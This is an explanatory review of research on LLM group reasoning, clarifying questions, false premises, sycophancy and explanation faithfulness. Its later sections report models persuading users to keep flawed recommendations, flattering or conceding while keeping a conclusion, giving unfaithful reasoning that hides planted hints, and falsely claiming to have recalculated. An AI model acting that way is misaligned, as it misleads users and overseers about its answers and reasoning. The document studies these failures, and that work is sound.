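In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced an experiment now called the hidden profile. *Consilience* (2026) explains that the facts known to every member of the group favour a plausible but inferior option, and the best option becomes clear only when members pool what each of them alone knows. It also cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which found that groups spent much more of their discussion on shared facts than on unshared ones, and were significantly less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) points out that voting doesn't solve the problem, because members need to exchange and combine their facts, and voting only counts their initial preferences.

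Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, ran the experiment on people and AI models. In one task, a group of four must choose where to send evacuees. Everyone knows that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, which makes it look like a poor choice. One member knows the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows a dam upstream is about to release water. The other two each have half the evidence against the tunnel to East Town. North Hill, which also has a driveway, is the right choice, but no member can work that out alone.

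| Who decided | Right before discussion | Right after discussion | Right with all the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human groups | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| Groups of GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed about half of the gap for people and less than a third for GPT-4.1. A larger set of 65 tasks tested 15 AI models, with each group made up of copies of the same model. The groups averaged 30.1%, compared with 80.7% for a model working alone with all the facts. The best groups, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

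Li and colleagues then tested whether the models failed to share the facts or to reason from them. On 18 of the tasks, GPT-4.1 groups were right only 3.7% of the time. When the researchers automatically added all of an agent's information to its first message, the groups were right 92.6% of the time. The agents could therefore use the facts once they had them, but did not share them. In a separate test on three tasks, telling the agents that others might have different information raised accuracy only to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%.

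The clinic manager and the LLM are in effect a group of two with a hidden profile. Both have the records, which favour closure, but only the manager knows about the telephone service. The agents in these experiments did not know that their information differed. The manager could work out that the LLM has only the information in its training and the uploaded file, but has to think of this at the right moment.

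### What patients leave out

A randomised trial by Bean and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, shows how this can happen with a chatbot. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, and members of the public had to decide what was wrong and what to do. In one, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out (University of Oxford, 2026). Some participants used an LLM, while a control group used any other sources they liked.

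GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ identified the conditions in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly, according to The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients*. People who used those three models identified relevant conditions in only about a third of cases and chose the right action in less than 44%, according to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

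The conversations explain part of the gap. About half of the cases where something went wrong appeared to do so because participants left out important symptoms or gave too little information, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). Bangor University (2026) noted in its summary that participants had all the details in front of them but often didn't know which ones the model needed. It added that the replies often mixed good and poor recommendations, so some participants may have received the right advice without recognising it.

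Patients can't be expected to know which symptom separates a hangover from a haemorrhage, and a doctor would ask, so The Star is a little harsh in describing the omissions as user error. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had since retired the tested model and that its current ones are much better at health questions. Better medical knowledge would reduce the models' own mistakes, but lack of knowledge can't explain most of the fall from about 95% to about a third. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) similarly concludes from the trial that the gap can arise from the interaction as well as from the model's errors. Whether newer models narrow the gap depends partly on whether they ask for what the user has left out.

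### Evidence that people see but do not use

Having the missing evidence may not be enough either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 223 physicians to decide whether to treat each of 60 fictitious patients with a new drug for an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The labels were meaningless because the drug's effectiveness was the same in both groups. After each decision, the physicians immediately learned whether the patient recovered. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

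In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, so the correct rating was 50 for both groups. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

| Experiment | Label | Share of patients treated | Average effectiveness rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug | High sensitivity | 89.3% | 69.5 | 50 |
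| Effective drug | Low sensitivity | 55.7% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug | High sensitivity | 78.3% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug | Low sensitivity | 36.8% | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians' treatment choices made the false labels look right. In the first experiment, at the average treatment rates, about 65% of the "high sensitivity" patients would recover, compared with about 48% of the others, because more of them received an effective drug. A physician could detect that the labels were false only by comparing treated patients in the two groups. Judging the drug's effect also required untreated patients, but physicians left only about three of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients untreated on average.

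Some physicians may have rated how often treated patients recovered, rather than how much the drug improved their chances. That would help explain the high ratings, since 70% of treated patients recovered in both experiments. But it wouldn't explain why the ratings differed between the groups, because treated patients recovered equally often whatever their label.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels could have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing about the invented disease, and their training encourages them to follow established classification systems unless they have a strong reason not to. They also couldn't question the AI, so the experiments don't show what effect dialogue would have had. Asking "Do treated patients with different labels recover at different rates?" would have been more useful than asking the system to explain a label, which might not have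 helped. The physicians already had data that could answer the question about recovery rates.

### Whether the AI asks

If a person doesn't know what to mention, the AI can ask, but Su and Cardie (2026) conclude in *Knowing but Not Showing* that models recognise ambiguity without showing it. They tested ten models on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who was the president?" with no year given. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When given only the question itself, no model asked for clarification on more than about 5% of the ambiguous ones, and most asked less often.

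That conclusion may overstate the models' insight, because many of them also labelled clear questions as ambiguous. The models were also old, with the newest from the GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 generations. When the researchers supplied Wikipedia passages with the question, the models asked even fewer clarifying questions. If the same happens with business records, giving an LLM a spreadsheet could make it less likely to ask about information the spreadsheet omits.

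Programming tests show a similar shortage of questions. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) found that nearly all models asked fewer questions before writing code than the tasks required. Extra reasoning before answering could improve the code but did not lead to more questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more, but many of its questions missed the important ambiguities.

Solving a problem, noticing that information is missing and asking a good question seem to be partly separate skills. *CLAIM* (2026) cites two earlier benchmarks in which models that could solve fully described problems often failed to identify what was missing from incomplete ones. In *LexPilot* (2026), a test of legal consultation in China, a model trained for law was relatively good at detecting omissions but worse than most general models at asking useful questions about them.

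*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models in whole consultations. Legal experts wrote two versions of each of 461 Chinese and US court cases, one containing what the client believed and the other what the court found. An AI model playing the client answered from the client's version. The model playing the lawyer could ask up to ten questions before writing a memo, which other AI models graded against both versions.

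In one example from the paper, a client believes that they have grounds for legal invalidity. The model accepts this theory, asks questions to confirm it rather than test it, and writes the unsupported conclusion into its memo. Such questions can be relevant to the case but useless for finding the error. Zhang and colleagues argue that a competent lawyer would separate the client's feelings from the facts the client can prove and the grounds the law recognises.

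The scores suggest that models collect facts better than they test them. GPT-5.5, the best of the 26 models, covered 84% of the facts the experts had listed but met only 58% of their requirements for follow-up and verification questions. It scored 54% on resolving the legal issues. GLM-5.1 covered 77% of the facts, met 36% of the question requirements, and scored 33% on the legal issues.

Models also did worse with clients who deferred to the lawyer or were reluctant to talk than with cooperative ones. Those clients were the least likely to volunteer a missing fact, so good questions mattered most with them. The clients and judges in this test were AI models, so the scores are better for comparing models than for predicting how real consultations would go.

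### False premises in the request

A user's request can also contain a false premise. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 300 false claims, first alone and then as part of a routine task.

| Model | Corrected the claim when it stood alone | Corrected it within a task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 68.3% |
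| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 79.7% |

The task instructions discouraged unsolicited comments, which partly explains why the models didn't comment on the claims. The researchers also prepared up to ten versions of the task for each claim, and models took a median of one to four attempts to accept a claim without comment. The figures may therefore be closer to a worst case than to the failure rate for a single request. Even so, the difference between models is large, and many ordinary requests ask for only the finished text, as when a manager asks for a 200-word closure notice with no commentary.

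Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to how the model responds rather than to missing knowledge. In the smaller model that they examined internally, the model assigned the false words about the same low probability whether or not it went on to correct them. But the models could recognise the claims in that test as false, whereas a model could not learn from general knowledge that this particular clinic has a telephone service. This failure also differs from giving way to an insistent user, because here nobody has argued with the model.

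Some false premises concern the method rather than the facts. In what programmers call the XY problem, someone wants to achieve X, decides that Y is the way to do it, and asks only about Y. *XYBench* (Yerukola, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) collects 8,115 such requests. In one, a baker wants to thicken icing that keeps sliding off cupcakes, but the icing slides because the cupcakes are still warm. On questions from programming and other online forums, models identified the misconception in at most 63% of cases, compared with 79% to 90% for human answers.

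The comparison favours the humans, because the researchers found these questions by searching for threads in which someone had already pointed out an XY problem. The models' results are still informative. They usually answered the literal request (75% to 92% of the time) but addressed the need behind it less often (33% to 71%). When they had to choose between two prepared responses, they picked the more useful one up to 84% of the time. "How can we close the clinic with the least disruption?" is an XY question if the manager's actual goal is to match services to demand.

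Correcting more premises would have a downside. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) argues that many benchmarks contain far more false premises than real conversations do, and that weak premise-checking makes answers to ordinary questions worse. False overrides pose the same problem. Suppose that 5% of requests rest on a false premise, and a model objects to 80% of those but also to 10% of sound ones. Of every 1,000 requests, it would object to 40 with false premises and 95 with true ones, and users might soon learn to ignore its objections.

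### When asking about assumptions helps

A follow-up prompt can bring out doubts that a model omitted from its first answer. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four models statistics about organisations adopting generative AI, all too weak to show cause and effect. The models withheld a causal conclusion in 91.7% to 100% of trials when asked to assess the evidence in an academic setting, but in only 6.7% to 18.3% when asked for practical advice on the same figures.

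Okumura then sent one more message: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." After this, the share of cautious responses rose to between 71.4% and 100%, depending on the model. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so this weakness isn't limited to old systems. A similar prompt might help the clinic manager, whose advice equates a fall in recorded visits with a fall in demand and leaves out other causes.

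The evidence was too weak in all six of the experiment's scenarios, so caution was always the right response. Okumura did not test whether the same prompt would also make a model back away from a well-supported conclusion. If it would, the user couldn't judge from the model's caution whether the original advice was sound.

Unlike an open request to "list your assumptions", the prompt also specified the type of weakness to look for. Research on warnings suggests that being specific matters. In their review, Blanchard and colleagues found that general reminders that an AI can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects on users. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail were more promising, although few studies had tested them.

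The user can also make a false premise easier to find by stating the goal. In XYBench, models gave better responses when the researchers told them the user's goal, though they still fell short of the human answers. The manager could write "I want to know whether patients still need this clinic" instead of asking only whether to close it. This would give the model a reason to consider whether visits are the right measure.

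Exchanging facts in a set order also produced large gains in the hidden-profile tasks, though smaller than those from automatically sharing everything each agent knew. Li and colleagues had each AI agent share one or two relevant facts and give one reason why the leading option might be wrong. After two rounds, each agent summarised the best evidence and the remaining uncertainty, then voted. Accuracy on the 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 80.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 72.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents did not need to know in advance which fact was missing. However, each had only a few facts to choose from, whereas the manager knows thousands of things about the clinic.

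Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, tested a gentler approach on people. They asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates, with some facts known to everyone and others to only one member. In two-thirds of the groups, an LLM that did not know the candidates' ratings summarised the chat, prompted quiet members and argued for alternatives when members agreed too quickly. All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5% of these groups, compared with 32.6% of groups without the LLM.

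Better sharing of facts may not explain the whole gain in accuracy. A group counted as correct only if its vote was unanimous, and groups with the LLM were much more likely to agree. When the LLM wrote to the whole group, members revealed an average of 2.3 of the six facts about the right candidate that were each known to only one member, compared with 1.7 in groups without the LLM. When it wrote to each member privately, accuracy rose just as much, but members did not reveal significantly more of these facts.

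## How AI models respond when they are challenged

A user who asks "Are you sure?" challenges the answer without requesting a particular fact, such as the mileage used in the van advice. This helps only if the model retracts wrong answers more often than right ones, and the larger that difference is, the more the user learns.

### What a retraction is worth

Suppose 20 of a model's 100 answers are wrong. The user challenges all 100 answers, and the model retracts 60% of the wrong ones and 40% of the right ones.

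| After the challenge | Wrong answers, of 20 | Right answers, of 80 | Chance that the first answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model retracts | 12 | 32 | 12 of 44, 27% |
| The model stands firm | 8 | 48 | 8 of 56, 14% |

Each answer had a 20% chance of being wrong before the challenge. That chance rises only to about 27% if the model retracts the answer, and falls only to about 14% if the model keeps it. A user who assumed that every retracted answer was wrong would be mistaken in 32 of 44 cases.

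The general rule is simplest in odds, the number of wrong answers for each right one:

odds of error after a retraction = odds before × (share of wrong answers retracted ÷ share of right answers retracted)

In this example, the odds that an answer is wrong start at 20 to 80, or 0.25. The model retracts wrong answers at 1.5 times the rate of right ones, so a retraction raises the odds to 0.375, a 27% chance of error. For a retracted answer to be as likely wrong as right, the model would have to retract wrong answers at four times the rate of right ones, such as 60% of its wrong answers and 15% of its right ones.

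Even when a retraction is evidence of a mistake, adopting the model's new answer can do harm. If every question had two possible answers and the user switched whenever the model retracted its answer, switching would correct 12 errors but introduce 32 new ones, and accuracy would fall from 80% to 60%. A retraction this weak justifies checking the answer further, but not switching to the new one.

When a question has more than two possible answers, a challenged model can replace one wrong answer with another. Many experiments report only how often a model changes from a wrong answer to the right one, so they understate how often it gives up a wrong answer.

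### Defending the error

The best-known evidence that a chatbot will defend its mistakes comes from a study at the Boston Consulting Group. Steven Randazzo, Katherine Kellogg, Hila Lifshitz, Karim Lakhani and colleagues gave consultants there a business case about a fictitious clothing company and asked them to use GPT-4 to recommend one of its brands for investment. According to Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, the researchers logged 4,339 prompts and examined how GPT-4 replied when 72 consultants tried to validate its output. The consultants checked facts, pointed out inconsistencies and argued for alternatives, according to a summary for businesses by Brandon Sneider (2026).

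Randazzo and colleagues sorted the persuasive moves in GPT-4's replies into 14 tactics, which appealed to credibility, logic or emotion. When a consultant challenged a recommendation, GPT-4 first gave more statistics to support it. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and stressed how carefully it had worked, but kept its conclusion. It used a wider mix of appeals when questioned further. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". According to the publisher's summary of MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, the volume of unrequested analysis could also overwhelm people and lead them to override their own judgement.

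*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) and Skills4Good AI's *is ai persuasion bombing you* both give a larger sample of 244 consultants, and the latter also mentions 132 attempts at validation. Most likely, 244 people used GPT-4 and 72 of them tried to validate its output, though this explanation appears in none of these accounts. The total of 4,339 prompts is consistent with it, since that would average about 18 per person for 244 people but 60 for 72. If so, roughly 70% of the consultants never challenged the model.

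The coding covers GPT-4's replies, not the consultants' decisions. Walsh and Stackpole give no figures for how many consultants dropped a sound objection or submitted a wrong recommendation, and Sneider gives none to support the claim that those who pushed hardest were the most likely to give in. These accounts also don't compare GPT-4's replies when it was wrong with its replies when it was right. If GPT-4 defended sound recommendations in the same way, the consultants could not have judged from its persistence whether it was mistaken.

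Downes (2026) objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the business case may have no correct answer. Sneider reports that the researchers deliberately chose a task beyond GPT-4's abilities. This suggests that they expected it to fail, but doesn't show how often it did. The study is good evidence of how GPT-4 argued, but much weaker evidence of how many errors survived as a result.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi, Schoenegger and colleagues, 2025) did measure decisions, using a ten-question quiz with two options per question. The 888 participants could earn bonuses for being the most accurate. Some worked alone, while others chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, or a person who earned money by persuading them. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the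 right or the wrong answer, much as in a consultancy experiment. The quiz-takers knew only that their partner might be a human or an AI, and might not be helpful.

| Persuader | Accuracy when it argued for the right answer | Accuracy when it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

A fluent defence of an answer is poor evidence that the answer is right. When the model argued for wrong answers, it lowered accuracy by 15 points from the 70.2% that people scored working alone, about twice the drop that human persuaders caused. People who chatted with the model were also more confident, averaging 78.9%, against 66.5% for those working alone.

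The model's persuasive advantage over the human persuaders shrank with practice, starting at about 13 points and falling by about one point with each question. Because the researchers told the model to mislead people, the experiment shows how persuasive a defence of a wrong answer can be, but not how often a model will offer one unprompted. Length may contribute to the effect, since the model's messages had more than twice as many words as the humans'. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that in separate research on political chatbots, the most persuasive ones supplied the most information and also the most misinformation.

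Tests of newer models have looked at whether they keep a wrong answer rather than at their rhetoric. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 problems that required tracking two counters through a small program. They inserted a step-by-step solution with one mistake as the model's earlier reply, then had the user dispute the answer. The model corrected the mistake in 57% of replies to one wording of the dispute and 38% of replies to another. When the inserted solution had no mistake, the model abandoned the answer in only 6% and 4% of replies, respectively.

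The model's response was much more informative here than in the worked example. If 20% of answers were wrong, about 70% of those the model abandoned would be errors under either wording. But 10% to 14% of the answers it kept would also be wrong, so its persistence would offer little reassurance. When challenged, the model abandoned a wrong answer less often if it came with a full derivation than if the same value was stated without one, by 29 and 41 percentage points. The test covered only 21 problem settings, and some of its results did not clearly recur on new problems or with another model.

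### Giving way when the answer was right

The opposite failure is sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues popularized a simple test of it in 2023. As *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) describes it, the user responds to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", and the researchers count how often the model changes its answer. In another 2023 experiment, Philippe Laban and colleagues asked only "are you sure?", and ten models changed an average of 46% of their answers across seven tasks, according to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026).

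*Not One Belief* (2026) notes that Sharma and colleagues traced AI models' tendency to agree with users partly to human preference judgements, which rewarded agreement. Developers use such judgements to train chat assistants. The problem became public in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too flattering and agreeable.

A count of changed answers does not distinguish capitulation from improvement. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) therefore separates "regressive" sycophancy, in which a model changes a right answer to a wrong one, from "progressive" sycophancy, in which it changes a wrong answer to a right one, and notes that the progressive kind is not clearly an error. *SycEval*, a 2025 test on mathematical and medical questions, put overall sycophancy at nearly 58%, but according to *PARROT* (2025), most of those changes were from wrong to right.

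Other models have done much worse. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found that, when their initial answers were right, pushback led a small Qwen model to switch to a wrong answer in 41.8% of cases and a small Llama model in 43.1%. When their initial answers were wrong, the same kinds of pushback corrected them in only 12.5% and 14.0% of cases. At those rates, accepting every revised answer would improve a user's accuracy only if the models' initial answers were right less than about a quarter of the time.

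Larger size and training for reasoning seem to reduce sycophancy. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) found that, within a model family, larger models were up to 81.4% less sycophantic and models trained for reasoning were up to 21.6% less sycophantic. Recent models still differ widely in how sycophantic they are.

Huang and Zhang tested eleven commercial models, including several from 2026. In one part of the study, each model judged each of 240 short moral stories, received a message from a user, and judged the story again. Some users asserted the opposite verdict, while others disputed the model's verdict without proposing another. To isolate the effect of the message, the researchers repeated every conversation without it. The figures below are the share of verdicts that changed with the message minus the share that changed without it, in percentage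 points.

| Model | User fairly confidently asserts the opposite | User mildly disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

The models' rankings under the two kinds of pushback were almost unrelated, so a model's score on one did little to predict its response to the other. Claude Opus 5 did not change its answers under either kind. That would count as a perfect score in a test of sycophancy, but users learn nothing when a model that never changes its answer keeps it. The researchers did not treat any verdict on the moral stories as correct, so these figures measure how easily a model changes its answer, not whether it was right to do so.

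### How the same model can do both

The same model can keep wrong answers and abandon right ones when challenged. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that committing to an answer makes a model more confident in it, so the model keeps the answer despite contrary evidence. The title also refers to the opposite tendency, a loss of confidence under criticism. The results for GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 suggest that which tendency prevails can depend on how the user objects.

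How a model responds to a challenge also depends on how consistent its answers were beforehand. Huang and Zhang asked each model about each story 21 times before applying any pressure. The effect of pushback was almost 40 points larger on stories where the model's answers were close to evenly split than on those where all 21 agreed.

A model can also sound as if it agrees with a challenge while keeping its answer. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) found that OLMo-2 7B, a small open model, began about 80% of its replies to a challenge with a concession such as "You're right", but abandoned only 19.7% of its correct answers. GPT-4 similarly apologized to the consultants without changing its conclusions. This is probably easier with an open-ended recommendation, where a model can concede a figure and leave the conclusion intact, than with a multiple-choice question, where it must either keep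 its answer or change it. To tell whether a model has retracted something, a user should check whether its conclusion has changed and ignore any apology.

### When a challenge leads to a correction

Lee's experiment also shows that a challenge that gives no reason can improve a model's answers if the model can write enough reasoning before its final answer. He gave small open models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad academic test, and ARC-Challenge, a school science test. After each answer, the user wrote, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model could reply freely up to a set number of tokens (words or parts of words), then had to give a final answer.

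| Model and test | Reply limit, in tokens | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |
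| OLMo-2 7B, ARC | 1,024 | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 |

The longer limit greatly increased corrections and had much less effect on how often the models abandoned right answers. On MMLU, 34% of Qwen3-4B's first answers were wrong. With the longer limit, at least 62% of the answers it changed had been wrong, so a change was useful evidence of an error. Even at 1,024 tokens, the model abandoned 38.7% of its right answers when its reply was cut short, compared with 12.4% when it finished. A user who demands a one-word reply may therefore lose most of the benefit of asking.

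*Not One Belief* reports the opposite, that empty challenges make right answers wrong but do not correct wrong ones. Short replies might account for some findings of this kind, but Lee's percentages may not apply to leading commercial assistants, which are far larger than the models he tested. His models had at most 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

The last row of the table shows why accurate models benefit less. OLMo-2 was much more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, but 76.6% of its first answers on ARC were right, so it had many more right answers that it could change to wrong ones. Lee calculates that, at the rates at which OLMo-2 changed its answers, challenges help only when less than 74.2% of first answers are right. The same break-even rule applies to a human reviewer, but here the model reviews itself. The measured loss in accuracy was too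 small to distinguish from chance.

Some, but not all, larger models can also correct themselves. On the counter problems, Huang and Zhang found that Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points when the user fairly confidently asserted the opposite and by 65 when the user mildly disputed the answer. When the user asserted the opposite to Haiku 4.5, it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones by about 17 points, so a retraction from Haiku on these problems was weak evidence that its first answer had been right.

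The two models may have differed because Sonnet 4.6 often showed calculations when challenged, whereas Haiku mostly changed its answer without showing any work. Without a challenge, 15% of Sonnet's second replies contained visible calculations. Under four of the six civil forms of pushback, 70% to 91% did, and most of those replies reached the right answer. When the user asserted the opposite, Haiku reversed itself in 98% of the replies that contained no visible calculation. The useful sign for a user is therefore new work they can follow, rather than the reversal itself.

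When Okumura asked recent models to reconsider cause and effect, they also added the caution that had been missing from their business advice. The first question may matter as much as the challenge. When users asked for help proposing or explaining a course of action, only 1 of 200 answers was properly cautious. In the one scenario where the user asked "How should we judge this?", Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were cautious every time. Okumura noticed this pattern only afterwards, and that scenario also differed from the others in its subject.

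Training a model to resist pressure could also stop it from correcting its mistakes. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes yielding to pushback that contains no new information from correcting a mistake after receiving relevant evidence. A developer would want to reduce such yielding while preserving the model's ability to correct itself. Lee tried something similar by altering Qwen3-4B's internal activity while it answered without reasoning. At one setting, the model stopped abandoning right answers, but its correction rate fell from 13.8% to 1.5% and its accuracy did not improve.

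### Reasons that did not produce the answer

If a model retracts an answer without giving a reason, a user who distrusts the retraction may ask the model to explain itself. The reply can still mislead if the explanation is unfaithful, meaning that the stated reason is not what produced the model's answer. Researchers can't read a model's reasons directly, so they introduce a known influence on the answer and check whether the explanation mentions it.

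In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues planted biases in prompts given to GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one test, they gave the models worked examples of multiple-choice questions with the options rearranged so that the right answer was always (A). The models then favoured (A) on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it. Across the tasks, the planted biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The explanations almost never mentioned the pattern, so a reader could have checked every stated reason without discovering it.

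In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied a similar test to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When adding the hint switched the model to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models acknowledged hints less often on harder questions.

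In 2025, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues showed that the problem can arise without a planted hint. They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X, and looked for models that consistently gave the same answer to both and justified each with a different argument. This happened in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The same year, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made the hints too complicated to use without working through them. The models' written reasoning nearly always showed that they had used the hint.

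Together these results suggest that written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model needs it to reach the answer than when a simple cue is enough. People often include such cues when they ask for advice. If the bakery owner mentions a preference for buying, the model may recommend buying for that reason but justify the choice entirely with running costs. Asking "why?" would produce the same justification, so a better test would be to ask the original question again in a new conversation without mentioning the preference.

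The same problem affects explanations for a change of mind. In one of Huang and Zhang's transcripts, Haiku 4.5 traced a program through 54 rounds and reached an answer on the correct side. After the user expressed the opposite opinion, the model wrote that it had recalculated, but it showed no calculation and its new value was wrong. The only difference from the matching conversation, in which the model kept its answer, was the user's remark, but the reply attributed the change to arithmetic.

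## Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

An honest reply to a challenge helps a person catch an error only if they understand the reply correctly and act on it. Most research on whether people do this concerns prediction models, such as those that score loan applications, rather than chatbots that write out their own reasons. Software can compute an explanation directly from a prediction model, which reduces the risk that the explanation will misrepresent the model, although many methods only approximate what the model does. If people still accept wrong advice after reading these explanations, more honest replies from chatbots may not be enough either.

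### What an explanation of a prediction contains

A prediction model turns inputs, such as an applicant's income and the size of the loan, into a result, such as "creditworthy". One common type of explanation shows how much each input mattered. A method called SHAP gives every input a positive or negative contribution, and the contributions add up to the difference between this prediction and the model's average prediction. Suppose a model's average prediction is a 70% chance of repaying, and its prediction for one applicant is 55%. The missing credit history might contribute −20 percentage points, the income +8 and the size of the loan −3, for a total of −15.

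A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the inputs that would flip the result. Software can answer several other questions about the same prediction:

| Question about the prediction | Answer in the invented case |
|---|---|
| Which inputs mattered most? | The missing credit history, then the income |
| What is the smallest change that would flip the result? | A credit history on file |
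| What would happen if the inputs were different? | Halving the loan would not change the result |
| How does one input affect predictions in general? | The chance of repaying rises with income, then levels off |
| Which steps led to the result? | No credit history, then a loan above the model's threshold |

All of these answers describe the model rather than the applicant. A loan officer who knows that the applicant repaid several loans abroad could see from the first two answers that the model's main reason doesn't apply. An officer with only the application form could read the same answers and find no grounds to object.

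A dashboard shows each type of explanation under its own tab, so users have to know which one they need. A conversational interface lets them ask in ordinary language. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) built an early system of this type, which they describe in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*. It interprets the user's question, computes the explanation, and presents it as a chat. When they tried it with a model that predicted disease, 73% of healthcare workers agreed that they would use it over existing systems, and 85% of machine-learning professionals agreed that it was easier to use.

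These benefits are real, particularly for people who can't interpret a chart of SHAP values, but they concern preference and convenience. A tool could score well on both while leading people to accept more wrong predictions. Lomo and Singh (2025), in *Interactive XAI and Appropriate Reliance*, expected dialogue to help people reject incorrect advice as well as accept correct advice, but they described a planned experiment and had no results.

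### Five ways to present the same loan advice

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, tested that expectation on 306 people recruited online. Each participant judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, using eleven facts about each. They first decided alone, then saw an AI's verdict and decided again. They earned a bonus of £0.05 for every right decision. The researchers chose applications on which the AI was right 70% of the time. In a pilot, people without AI were right about 60% of the time.

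The participants were in five groups of 61 or 62. The first saw only the AI's verdict. The second also had a dashboard with the five types of explanation in the table above. The third got the same explanations through a scripted chat, in which they picked questions from a menu. The fourth used a version of the chat that steered them towards the three facts they had named as most important to their first decision. The fifth could type anything to an agent running on GPT-4, which selected an explanation and put it into words.

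| What participants had besides the verdict | RSR | RAIR | Agreement with the AI | Accuracy | Average time, in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.57 | 0.35 | 74% | 62% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 0.29 | 0.50 | 86% | 65% | 34 |
| Scripted chat | 0.23 | 0.60 | 89% | 67% | 52 |
| Scripted chat about their own reasons | 0.26 | 0.52 | 85% | 64% | 45 |
| LLM agent | 0.11 | 0.48 | 89% | 63% | 62 |

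RSR, the rate at which people kept a right first answer when the AI was wrong, was significantly lower in all four groups that had explanations than in the group that had only the AI's verdict. People with the LLM agent spent nearly three times as long as the verdict-only group and gave up far more of their right answers. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and every group would have done better by accepting all of the AI's verdicts.

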